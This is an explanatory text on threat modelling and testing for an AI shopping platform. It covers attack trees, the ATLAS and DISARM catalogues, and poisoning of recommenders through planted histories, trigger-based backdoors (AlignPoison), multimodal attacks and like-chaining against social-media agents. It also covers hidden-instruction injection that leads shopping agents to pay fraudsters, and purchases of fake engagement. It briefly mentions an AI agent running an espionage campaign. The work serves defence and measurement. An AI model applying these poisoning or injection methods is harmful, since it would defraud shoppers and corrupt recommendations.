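An attack tree shows how an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is at the top, the steps or alternatives are below it, and each of those may have branches of its own. Where an attacker needs all of the steps, their costs add up. Where any one will do, only the cheapest counts. Suppose the fraudster wants shoppers' agents to pay for goods that never arrive. That takes three things:

- a seller account under a false identity, for $300;
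- a way to make agents choose the listing, which can be a hidden instruction for $50, a sponsored slot for $400, or 100 fake reviews for $800;
- a way to withdraw the money before Pannier freezes it, for $200.

The cheapest attack costs $300 + $50 + $200 = $550. If Pannier blocks hidden instructions completely, the fraudster can still commit the fraud by buying the sponsored slot, but the attack then costs $900, which is $350 more.

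These sums assume that every step works. If only one hidden instruction in ten succeeds and each new attempt costs another $50, the expected cost of that step is 50 / 0.1 = $500. The sponsored slot would then be the better choice, and blocking hidden instructions would hardly affect this fraudster. So a team needs to test the agent and measure success rates before it can trust the tree. *STRIDE-AI* includes trees as the third of its four steps, after the diagram and the list of threats.

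A tree also contains only the branches that someone thought of. This one leaves out an attacker who buys a shopper's stolen password and asks the agent for gift cards.

### Catalogues of known attacks

Teams can look for branches they have missed by checking catalogues of techniques that attackers or researchers have already used. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue for AI systems. It sorts techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage and links them to mitigations and case studies. In autumn 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025), MITRE also began to record the amount of evidence for each technique. The lowest level, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Pannier's team can use these labels to deal with proven attacks before speculative ones.

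ATLAS changes quickly. It grew from 66 techniques in that release to 84 by November 2025, according to the security company Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE now updates it every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). Their project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and extended coverage of agents. A team should therefore note the date of the version it used.

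ATLAS is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, such as those using stolen passwords. In October 2026, ATT&CK contained 227 techniques for attacking company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates*. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describe another catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework, which applies to Pannier's fraudster.

The number of techniques that apply to a system is a poor measure of its danger. The AI company Anthropic scored a cyber-espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025 at 100, the maximum on its risk scale, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. They stood out because they had an AI agent run the attack and link its stages together, which a count of techniques would not show.

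The state's campaign would go well beyond the app. Its operators might post screenshots of a frightening Pannier summary on social media and publish an article about it under an invented journalist's name. DISARM, a catalogue launched in 2019 and modelled on ATT&CK, covers this kind of behaviour. Debunk.org, in *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, reports that version 1.6.1 has 391 techniques and sub-techniques, grouped under 16 tactics and four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. Each entry has a code, such as T0085.001 for developing AI-generated text, so that analysts can compare cases across languages.

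DISARM doesn't identify the people behind a campaign or measure its reach and effect, and two analysts may code the same behaviour differently. Codes also change. In two investigations, Debunk.org labelled the creation of inauthentic accounts with a code that is missing from version 1.6.1. The catalogue also includes 140 countermeasures, but the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* advises caution with them because volunteers collected them in 2019 from countries with different values and the list includes censorship.

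### Ranking the entry points

By now the team has more entry points than it can test. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, developed the idea into a formula. Each resource that an attacker can use gets a ratio:

damage-to-effort ratio = damage potential / effort

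The attack surface is then a set of three sums:

attack surface = (Σ ratios of methods, Σ ratios of channels, Σ ratios of data items)

Methods are the functions in a program that an attacker can call, channels are connections such as network sockets, and data items include files. The level of privilege a method runs with represents potential damage, and the access rights needed to call it represent effort. A function that has full control of the machine, scored 5, and that anyone can call, scored 1, has a damage-to-effort ratio of 5. A function that has ordinary privileges, scored 3, and that only an administrator can call, scored 4, has a ratio of 0.75.

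The metric works best for comparing two versions of one program. If a new release of Pannier's agent can open more connections, the total for channels goes up. But the feature that accepts reviews scores low because it runs with few privileges, even though a review can lead to a payment. The score doesn't reflect that risk because the formula adds up resources separately and ignores the paths between them. The formula also doesn't account for who is attacking, so the score is the same for the seller and the state.

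The table below gives cost, reach and the time needed to undo the damage, then the three entry points most attractive to each attacker.

| Entry point | Cost to the attacker | Reach | Time to undo | Seller | Fraudster | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a listing | $50, plus $300 for a new seller account | Shoppers and agents that view the item | Hours, plus refunds | | 2 | |
| Customer reviews | $400 for 50 | Everyone who sees one product's summary | Days | 1 | | 3 |
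| Log of clicks and purchases | $4,000 | Shoppers across a whole category | Weeks, to clean the log and retrain | | | |
| Sponsored slots | $400 | An audience the attacker chooses | Hours | 3 | | |
| Outside web pages the agent reads | $100 | Agents that visit the page | Hours, but payments may be lost | | 3 | |
| Agent's chat box, from a stolen account | $10 per account | One shopper | Gift cards are gone for good | | 1 | |
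| Human moderators | $200 for false reports, $20,000 for a bribe | Any listing the attacker picks | Days, or months for a bribe | 2 | | 2 |
| Language model from a supplier | $500,000 | Every shopper | Months | | | 1 |

The seller has little money, so it cares about the return on each dollar. If 50 reviews bring in $2,000 of extra profit, they return five times their cost. False reports that get a rival's kettle suspended for a few days might return three times their cost, and a sponsored slot might return twice its cost. Corrupting the log would affect more shoppers, but it costs twice the seller's budget.

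The entry point that gives the fraudster the best return hardly involves AI. If half of the stolen accounts still work, the fraudster pays $20 on average for a $100 gift card, a fivefold return. The fake listing costs $550 and brings in $1,200, about twice its cost, if 40 agents each pay $30 before Pannier closes it. A team that had looked only for new kinds of attack would have spent its time on the listing.

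Cost hardly matters to the state as long as the attack fits its budget, so ranking attacks by their ratio of damage to effort is misleading here. The attack that reaches the most people and takes longest to repair should rank first, which here is a poisoned model. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned models that summarise a text wrongly whenever it contains a particular phrase, and hidden behaviours that survive further training by the customer. A compromised supplier could use the formula's brand name as the phrase. Bribing a moderator ranks second because the moderator could keep false reviews online. Posting false reviews without a moderator's help ranks third because Pannier can delete them within days.

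The company still has to decide which of the three lists to address first. It might start with stolen accounts and fake reviews, which thousands of people have the means to try, and ask the model's supplier for evidence of the supplier's own security. The order would change if Pannier sold medicines, or if its agent could spend thousands of dollars at a time.

### How a map goes wrong

Teams tend to include the software in their diagrams and forget the people around it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods, and developers rated each one lowest for finding threats that involve human behaviour. If Pannier's diagram leaves out the moderators, the team may not ask what happens when 200 accounts report an honest seller on the same evening. They may also overlook advertisers, whose sponsored items generate clicks that enter the same log as ordinary clicks, so the recommender learns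 from paid popularity.

Such an omission shows up when data changes in a way that no arrow on the diagram explains. For example, a listing disappears although neither its seller nor any program removed it, or an item stays high in recommendations after its advertising has ended. The team can search for these cases by taking a week of records from each data store and checking that the diagram has an arrow for everyone who wrote to it.

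A map can include every part of a system and still miss a weakness if different teams analyse the parts separately. Pannier's summary team may decide that the worst outcome is a misleading paragraph, which a shopper can check against the reviews. The agent team may treat summaries as the company's own text and let the agent rely on them. Both judgements seem reasonable, but together they let a reviewer influence a payment. The teams' documents will show the same flow marked as untrusted in one and trusted in another, and tests will fail on the whole chain even though each component passes on its own. Testers can check for this on a private copy of the app by adding a harmless, unusual claim about a kettle to a review and seeing whether the agent later gives it as a reason to buy.

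Maps also go out of date. When Pannier launched, its agent could order only physical goods for delivery to the shopper's saved address, so a stolen account was worth little and belonged near the bottom of the table. Then another team let the agent buy gift cards, and a stolen account became the fraudster's best option. A map is out of date if it shows a tool, spending limit or data source that the running system lacks, or omits one that the system has. A program can compare the agent's actual permissions with those on the map at every release. Developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted threat modelling to connect to the tickets they already use to track their work. If the ticket for gift cards had required a new row in the table, someone would have had to work out what a stolen account was now worth.

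## Testing recommendation algorithms with planted data

Threat modelling can show that fake clicks and purchases reach Pannier's recommender, but not how many it takes to move a product up the ranking, so the $4,000 in the team's table was a guess. Testers can replace the guess with a measurement by planting invented user histories in a copy of the system and seeing what changes.

### How a few invented readers raise a book

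Collaborative filtering predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a 2005 workshop paper by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, gives an example of how to mislead it. Alice has rated four books from 0 (dislike) to 1 (like). Eve, an author, wants the system to recommend her book to Alice, so she registers five fake readers. Each has the same ratings as a real reader, plus a top rating for Eve's book.

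The table shows Alice, the three real readers most like her and the two most useful fakes. Similarity here is the correlation between two people's ratings, which is 1 when the ratings rise and fall together.

| Reader | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Eve's book | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| Real reader A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
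| Real reader B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Real reader C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Fake reader 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake reader 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

Before the attack, a system that copies the rating of the most similar reader predicts 0.0 for Eve's book, which is reader A's rating. After the attack it predicts 1.0, which is fake reader 1's rating. Averaging the ratings of the three most similar readers doesn't help much. The prediction still rises from (0.0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.13 to (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.0) / 3 = 0.67, and the system recommends the book to Alice.

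### From guesswork to optimisation

Eve's attack requires her to know other people's ratings exactly, which is unrealistic. Shyong Lam and John Riedl studied attacks that require less knowledge in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), and attacks with fake profiles have been known as shilling ever since. As Burke and colleagues report, Lam and Riedl's "random attack" drew the fake ratings from around the average of the whole dataset. Their "average attack" drew them from around each item's own average, which many sites display, and it worked significantly better.

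Lam and Riedl also found that both attacks did less damage to item-based filtering, which compares the rating patterns of items instead of people. Burke and colleagues then designed an attack for that method. The fake readers give Eve's book and the books Alice likes the same high rating, and vary their ratings of the other books. In the example, the similarity between Alice's favourite book and Eve's rises from −0.78 to 0.77. So changing the algorithm to stop one attack may only lead the attacker to write different profiles.

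Later attackers let a computer choose the profiles. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, describes two families of attack. Gradient attacks treat every fake click as an adjustable number and calculate which small changes would raise the target most. The attacker needs to know what type of recommender is in use, and these attacks lose some of their effect when the program turns the numbers back into whole clicks. Neural attacks train a network to write fake histories that look real. An attacker who knows nothing about the recommender can use a few accounts they control to check whether the target is rising.

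### The test procedure

Testers start by building a replica of the recommendation system. An operator can copy its own log and code, while outside researchers usually train a model of similar design on public data. The testers then set how many fake histories the attacker can add, such as 1% of all histories, and what the attacker knows. For example, the attacker might see the catalogue and the recommendations but not the code. The program that writes the fake histories may use only that knowledge, because otherwise the test could overstate the damage such an attacker can do.

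The testers add the planted data to the training data, retrain the model with the same settings, and give identical test histories to the retrained model and a clean one. If the target's rank differs between the two, the cause is either the planted data or the random choices made during training. Retraining the clean model a few times shows how much the target's rank varies by chance alone.

Three measures are common. The oldest applies to systems that predict ratings:

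prediction shift = average of (prediction after planting − prediction before)

In Alice's case, with one neighbour, the shift is 1.0. But Lam and Riedl pointed out that a large shift may not matter. If an item goes from two stars to three and the ten items on a user's screen all have more than four, the user never sees the difference. So most recent tests look at the top of the list:

hit rate at K = test users whose top K contains the target / all test users

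Some users would have seen the target anyway, so the fairest figure subtracts them:

lift at K = 100 × (hit rate at K of the poisoned model − hit rate at K of the clean model)

Suppose the clean model puts the target in the top ten for 3 of 300 test histories, and the poisoned model does so for 133. The lift is 100 × (133 − 3) / 300 = 43.3 percentage points. Some researchers call this number an attack success rate, although it is a difference between two rates.

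### AlignPoison

Most of the older attacks targeted systems that score a list of candidates. In *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026), a team from two American universities and Meta tested generative recommenders, the kind that Pannier uses. In the paper's case study, each item has an identifier made of three codes, which the model outputs in order as if they were words.

The attacker wants to promote an obscure item, the target, only to people who have just looked at a particular popular item, the trigger. In one test case, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal hose clamp. For one shopper whose history ended with the caliper, the clean model did not rank the clamp in its top 50 recommendations, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

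Zhang and colleagues allow this attacker to plant up to 1% of the training histories, view the full catalogue, and query the recommender with any history and see its top results. The attacker can't see the model's internals, the system that assigns codes to items, real users' histories or exact popularity figures, and can't edit product descriptions. This attacker is weaker than a white-box attacker, but has more query access than an ordinary shop would give. Shops don't let users submit invented histories, so an attacker would have to build each one by browsing with a real account.

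The data came from two categories of Amazon reviews, industrial supplies and office products, and from MicroLens, a collection of short videos. Each dataset provided between 36,000 and 40,000 training interactions. The targets came from the least popular 20% of items and the triggers from the 20 most popular items. The recommender was built on Qwen2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

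In a preliminary experiment, the team planted histories made of random items followed by the target. When these histories made up 1% of the data, they raised the target's top-ten hit rate on the industrial dataset by 0.1 points. When the team inserted the trigger just before the target and changed nothing else, the hit rate rose by 43.3 points, because the model had learned that the target follows the trigger.

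The full AlignPoison method also chooses the items that come before the trigger. It queries the clean recommender with sequences of one or two items and scores each sequence by how highly the recommender then ranks the trigger and how often the sequence's items appear in recommendations generally. Real shoppers are likely to follow a high-scoring sequence on their way to the trigger. The method uses high-scoring sequences in most of its planted histories and spreads the rest across other sequences.

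The table gives the percentage-point lift in the top ten. The fourth column shows the best of three earlier methods, which the team adapted by adding the trigger.

| Dataset and planted share | Random items, no trigger | Random items plus trigger | Best earlier method plus trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Industrial, 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
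| Office, 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens, 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison is clearly better than random items plus a trigger on the videos and when the budget is small. Its largest advantage, about 16 points, came in the top 20 on industrial supplies with 0.5% planted. But on office products at 1% it is hardly better, and in the top three and top five it does slightly worse. The simpler attack is more worrying for a defender, because a seller could carry it out without any queries or mathematics.

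Oddly, doubling the planted share on MicroLens slightly reduced the lift, and on office products it cut the lift of one earlier method from 11.5 points to 5.0. The tables give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The lift also applies only to histories that end with the trigger. If one shopper in a hundred has just viewed the caliper, a lift of 43.3 points means that about four more shoppers in every thousand are shown the clamp. That may still be worth a lot to the seller, since people who look at calipers buy tools. A change this small would also hardly show in the shop's overall statistics.

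Ordinary recommendations stayed roughly as good as before. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the top ten included the item a user chose next, using histories that did not end with a trigger. For industrial supplies, the share was 8% with clean data and 9% with 1% planted data. For office products, it fell from 13% to 12%. On MicroLens, it fell from 6% to 5%, and to 4% in the run with fewer planted histories. The team calls this a minor drop, although 4% is a third lower than 6%. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack on the shopping data.

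The experiment doesn't show that generative recommenders are easier to poison than older kinds, because the team didn't run the same attack on a conventional recommender trained on the same data.

### Recommenders that read text and pictures

AlignPoison does not change product descriptions, but many newer recommenders use a language model to read them. Sellers write those descriptions, so an attacker has another input to manipulate.

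Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined rewritten product titles with fake users in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*. Their attacker sees 20% of the real interactions and can send the recommender a limited number of queries, but doesn't know its standing instructions. The attacker uses a language model to propose instructions, mix and alter the best ones over several rounds, and keep whichever best reproduces users' observed choices. The attacker then trains a replica of the recommender with those instructions and uses it to plan the fake users' histories. A second routine rewrites the target product's title in the style of popular products. For example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" became "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz".

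The attack beat earlier ones, but its absolute effect was tiny. On a dataset of beauty products, the share of users whose top ten recommendations included the target rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about 4 to 16 of 40,226 users. The attacker needed 2% fake users, or about 800 accounts, to reach those 12 extra people. On a dataset of books, the target never entered the top ten.

*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger effects on recommenders that combine text with pictures. These systems are partly protected because, if someone changes only the description of a cheap jacket, the photograph still ties it to other cheap jackets. VENOMREC therefore changes both together. It averages the representations of best-selling items in the same category, then edits the target item's text and image features in small alternating steps until their combined representation is close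 to that average.

An attacker who controlled 0.1% of users, about 39 accounts in the clothing dataset, got the target into the top 20 recommendations for 71.7% of test users. In the toys dataset, the figure was 86.7%. In the clothing dataset, attacks on pictures alone reached at most 12.5%, attacks on text alone 5.7%, and attacks on user histories alone 13.3%.

These numbers probably overstate the danger. The attacker plans with CLIP and T5, public models for images and text, and the recommender under test uses models from the same two families. The method also alters the numerical features that a network extracts from a picture, but a real attacker would have to produce an image file with those features. An unknown jacket that suddenly reaches seven in ten shoppers would also be easy to notice, unlike a hose clamp that appears only after a caliper.

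The three experiments can't be ranked by their headline figures because Zhang and colleagues count only people who have just seen the trigger, the other two teams count general users, and all three use different data and models. In *RecAD*, Wang and colleagues had already complained that inconsistent datasets and settings make comparisons in this field unfair.

### Feeds read by AI agents

Some people now let AI agents run their social media accounts, including liking posts. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) tested whether planted posts can take over the feed such an agent sees. The attacker doesn't need fake users, because the agent's own likes lead the recommendation algorithm to show it more of the planted posts.

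The team used OASIS, a simulated social platform. It ranks each post by its similarity to the user's profile, multiplied by a bonus for similarity to the posts the user liked most recently:

score = similarity to profile × (1 + average similarity to recent likes)

An ordinary post might have a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted one 0.68, so the ordinary post ranks higher on the profile alone. If the agent has just liked several posts that closely resemble the planted one, the planted post might have a similarity of 0.95 to those likes and the ordinary post 0.60. The planted post then scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33 and ranks above the ordinary post, which scores 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

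The attacker has to get the agent to like those earlier posts, so the attack uses five stages of posts. Posts in the first stage fit the user's biography almost perfectly, and each later stage fits it a little less well. The attacker publishes all 200 posts at once and never reacts to what the agent does. The stages appear in the ranking roughly in order because the agent's likes at each stage move the next stage's posts up.

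In simulations with 50 user profiles and 400 rounds of browsing, posts from the last stage took an average of 179 to 247 rounds to first fill half of the ten-post feed, depending on the model behind the agent. The average with GPT-5.4 was 234 rounds. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts entered the candidate pool only because of the bonus, since they matched the profile too poorly to qualify without it. An agent built on the OpenClaw software showed a similar pattern.

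Xing and colleagues also gave the posts features that language models tend to favour, such as a hint of expertise or a claim to be trending. GPT-5.4-mini liked these posts about 12% to 18% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary posts. GPT-5.4-nano liked them about as often as ordinary ones, but the chain still worked.

The simulation made the attack easier in several ways. It had only 2,000 ordinary posts, so the planted ones made up 9% of the total, a far larger share than in AlignPoison. No other users were active, recent posts had no advantage, and nobody published anything new. The system also removed posts that the agent had liked, which left fewer well-matched ordinary posts and may have helped the later stages rise. The bonus still matters, because the later stages took over the feed sooner when the team gave recent likes more weight. The experiment did not test whether the posts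 changed anything the agent did besides liking.

### Defences and what they cost

The usual defence is to find and delete fake profiles before training. Some detectors learn from profiles labelled as real or fake, while others look for unusual patterns without labels. Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors on AlignPoison. One of them starts from a few suspicious accounts and spreads suspicion to accounts that share items with them. With its threshold set to flag 1% of honest users, it caught at most 1.2% of the fakes, about as many as picking accounts at random would catch.

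The other detector measures how far a history is from typical ones inside the model. Given one real and one planted history, it would pick out the planted one 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Against an older attack that fills profiles with popular items, it would be right 88% to 94% of the time. Detectors tuned to old attacks can therefore give an operator false confidence.

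Even a good detector harms honest users when fakes are rare. Suppose Pannier has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest users would flag 8,000 fakes and 9,900 honest users. If Pannier suspended all the flagged accounts, more than half would belong to honest users.

A gentler option is to keep suspicious histories but give them less weight during training. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes LoRec, a system that does this by using a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud. According to the survey, attackers use language models too, and the fake users they create are more realistic and harder to detect. Wrongly suspected customers avoid suspension but get worse recommendations, and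 people with unusual tastes are most at risk. Running a language model on every user is also expensive.

Another kind of robust training adds simulated attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. This takes more computing and prepares the model mainly for attacks the developers thought of.

Pannier could also limit the influence of new accounts. If it counted their histories at a tenth of the normal weight for 90 days, an attacker would need roughly ten times as many accounts, or would have to wait three months. But the rule would also discount genuine new customers. If they make 20% of all purchases, it would discard 18% of the evidence the recommender learns from, including much of the evidence of changing tastes. It also wouldn't stop the attack described in The Like Trap, in which the likes come from the victim's own established account.

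Cleaning up item text has so far achieved little. Guan and colleagues tried two text filters and a detector of fake histories against VENOMREC on the clothing data. Top-20 exposure fell from 71.7% to 68.2% at best, and the filter that normalises spelling raised top-five exposure from 11.6% to 14.8%. The defences barely changed accuracy, but they gave almost no protection. None of them examined the pictures. A filter for machine-written titles would also have trouble with the eyebrow pencil, because honest sellers polish their listings with the same tools.

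For trigger attacks, a simple count may work better than a general detector. In the MicroLens data, each target appeared only one to five times before the attack. Afterwards it appeared many more times, nearly always straight after the same popular item. An operator could list rare items with this pattern and have a person review them. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would also flag innocent cases, such as a new accessory that a shop advertises next to the main product. An attacker who knew the rule could hide the pattern by planting the target after several different items, though this would take more effort. Testers would have to try that version too.

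### Do small replicas predict anything about real systems?

None of these 2026 experiments was run on a working platform. A production recommender learns from far more data, filters out suspicious accounts first, retrains often and applies further rules to its results before anyone sees them. *RecAD* also notes that platforms tie accounts to email addresses and phones. That makes it hard to hijack real users' histories on a large scale, and presumably makes fake accounts more expensive too.

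The number of histories an attacker must plant is the most serious of these points. One per cent of the industrial dataset is fewer than 400 histories, but for a shop with 100 million histories it is a million. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset, so their results don't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of histories. The answer probably depends on the trigger. A planted step from the caliper to the clamp competes with everything that real shoppers do after viewing the caliper. In a large shop, a few hundred fake histories might have little effect if 50,000 real ones include the trigger, but they might outnumber the real ones for a less popular product. The attacker could choose a less popular trigger, but would reach fewer customers.

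Frequent retraining offers only limited protection against planted data. If Pannier retrains every week on the last 90 days of data, a planted history is used in about 13 rounds of training before it drops out. Until then, retraining removes the effect only if someone has deleted the fakes from the log. Frequent retraining also lets the attacker see results sooner.

Filters matter more, but their value depends on which signals they use. The AlignPoison results suggest that some standard detectors would miss most of the fakes. A company may have better signals that public datasets lack, such as payment details, device data and typing speed, but outside researchers can't measure how much these help.

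According to *RecAD*, researchers have shown over two decades that attacks on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp are feasible, and people can buy fake engagement on large platforms today. This is strong evidence that the problem also exists outside laboratories, but it doesn't show how large a lift to expect from a trigger attack on a modern generative recommender.

The criticism is right about the size of the effect, since a 43-point lift in a small model is no reason to expect one in a real shop. It applies less to comparisons within one experiment. Random planting and trigger planting used the same model, data and budget, so the difference in results on all three datasets came from the trigger. A developer can reasonably conclude that the order of items in a history deserves attention, as well as how often each item appears.

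A company can answer many of the remaining questions by testing a copy of its own system. The testers submit labelled fake histories at the point where real ones enter, so that the fakes have to pass the company's filters. They never show the poisoned model to customers. They record how many fakes get through the filters and how far the target item rises in the recommendations. Repeating the test with a tenth, a third and all of the log shows whether the number of fakes needed grows with the data. If a full retraining costs too much, they can test one product category at several data sizes and use the trend to estimate the result for the full system.

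Pannier could use the test to estimate the price of an attack. Suppose the test shows that 2,000 surviving histories lift a kettle by 10 points, and that the filters stop half of what an attacker submits. The attacker then needs 4,000 histories, which at $1 each cost $4,000, as the team guessed. If the filters stopped nine in ten, the attack would cost $20,000, and the team could compare that increase with the price of the better filter and the number of real customers it would block.

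## Testing live platforms

Pannier can plant fake histories in a copy of its own system and measure the result. Outside researchers who want to know how easily someone could manipulate TikTok or X have no copy, so they must experiment on the running service or obtain the company's records. The four main methods are buying fake engagement and tracking what happens to it, running scripted accounts and recording what appears in their feeds, reordering volunteers' feeds, and requesting internal data under European law.

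The results are easy to overinterpret. If a campaign buys 5,000 likes for a candidate's video, anyone can check the counter to see that the seller delivered them. It is harder to show that the recommender then put the video in front of more people, because a platform can display a like but ignore it when ranking. It is harder still to show that the extra viewers voted differently.

### Buying fake engagement

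The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has run six tests since 2019 in which it buys inauthentic engagement, meaning likes, views, comments or follows from fake or hired accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. It then ordered engagement for all of them from ten commercial sellers.

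The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, which the team traced to 30,011 fake accounts. After four weeks the team counted how much of the engagement was still online, and after five weeks it checked how many of the accounts still existed.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement remaining, 2024 | Fake engagement remaining, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
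| VKontakte | 96% | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| X | 82% | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| YouTube | 55% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Instagram | 22% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
| TikTok | 4% | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts in 2025, up from about 13% in 2024. Each platform has equal weight in the average, regardless of how many fake accounts the team found there. VKontakte, a Russian network, went from 2% to 96%, which alone accounts for about 13 points of the rise. Without VKontakte, the 2025 average is 43%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that VKontakte's jump would fit a wider tightening of digital control, though their experiment can't establish the cause.

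The comparison with 2024 is also inexact. In that year's report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) gave the average as 15%, measured over four weeks instead of five. They used six sellers and 44 posts, and suspected that the platforms missed the test because it was so small. Still, YouTube's increase from 2% to 55% is too large to be explained by an extra week.

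Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its likes. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, while Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and left all of their engagement. A platform that reports only how many accounts it has closed can therefore look more effective than it is.

The 2025 report contradicts itself in several places. According to its text, 83.13% of the fake engagement on TikTok remained, which it calls a weak result, but its table gives 68.13%, which would put TikTok ahead of Facebook and VKontakte. According to the summary, X removed about half of the fake accounts, which is the 2024 figure, but the body gives 82%.

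The cost is unclear too. In one passage, €252 is the price of the engagement on the 126 posts, but in the summary it is the price of a separate test with advertisements. The advertising test cost €251 (€130 for views and €121 for comments), so the €252 probably refers to that test. The section on payments lists ten cryptocurrency transfers to the sellers, worth about $230. On any of these readings, the test cost hundreds of euros.

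In the advertising test, the team bought ready-made accounts that could run adverts and used them to promote AI-generated posts. The adverts received 206,234 views. The team then ordered fake comments on them. Instagram let through more than three times the number ordered, X about 25% and YouTube about 21%. Facebook let through less than 1% and TikTok none, although TikTok deleted the fewest fake accounts of any platform.

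TikTok was also the only company to discuss the results with the team. It removed the fake activity from a sample of posts the team showed it, but not from the other posts. So TikTok could recognise the activity once someone pointed it out, but its routine checks had missed it.

None of this shows that the purchases affected rankings. To test that, researchers could publish 100 harmless posts, buy likes for 50 chosen at random, and compare how many real people each half reached. The StratCom team bought engagement for every post, so it had no comparison group. Even with one, an outsider would struggle to separate real viewers from bots in the public view count. The advertising views show only that a platform distributes paid content.

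Buying engagement breaks the platforms' rules and funds the trade under study. The team limited the harm by keeping its posts non-political. Latvia's financial intelligence unit tried to trace the ten payments but could follow only four from end to end. One of those went to a seller, probably based in Russia, whose wallet had received about $265,000 since September 2023. The unit warned that the exchange holding the wallet might be breaching EU sanctions. Anyone who repeats the test should check for possible sanctions breaches before paying.

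### What a fake account costs

Researchers can watch the same market more cheaply by collecting prices, since they don't have to buy anything. Most platforms send a code by text message to confirm a new account, so someone who wants thousands of accounts has to rent access to thousands of phone numbers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what this costs, using data from more than 500 manipulation services. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report from the index that, between 2024 and 2025, the minimum price rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for X and VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok.

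Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues published the index's first results in *Science* in December 2025. A verification cost $4.93 on average with a Japanese number and $0.26 with an American one. Prices rose by 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts in countries about to hold national elections. Both apps can show a user's phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. The increases suggest that buyers wanted the accounts for political purposes, but it's impossible to tell from the price who bought an account or what they did with it.

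Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high price partly as a sign of good defences. It is a better measure when combined with how long accounts last:

cost per surviving account = price of an account / share of accounts that survive

In the 2025 data, a fake account that survived for five weeks cost about the same on X as on TikTok. An account cost 1.3 euro cents on X and 7.2 cents on TikTok, but only 18% of the fake accounts on X survived that long, compared with 96% on TikTok. Dividing each price by the survival rate gives 7.2 cents per surviving account on X and 7.5 cents on TikTok. The equivalent figure is about one cent for Instagram and nearly €18 for VKontakte. These estimates are rough because they assume that accounts bought individually last as long as those the engagement sellers use.

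### Scripted test accounts

To test a recommender, researchers can register new accounts and have a program operate them. The program might follow two rival candidates, watch every video for the same number of seconds and log what the feed offers next. Because the accounts behave identically towards both candidates, a consistent difference in the videos offered comes from the platform and the supply of videos, not from a user's habits.

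Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 such experiments on TikTok over 27 weeks of the American presidential race. They trained some accounts on Republican videos and others on Democratic ones. The Republican accounts received about 12% more recommendations that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did. The gap remained after the team controlled for the videos' likes, views and shares. That makes popularity alone a less likely explanation, although outsiders can't see watch time and other signals that TikTok uses.

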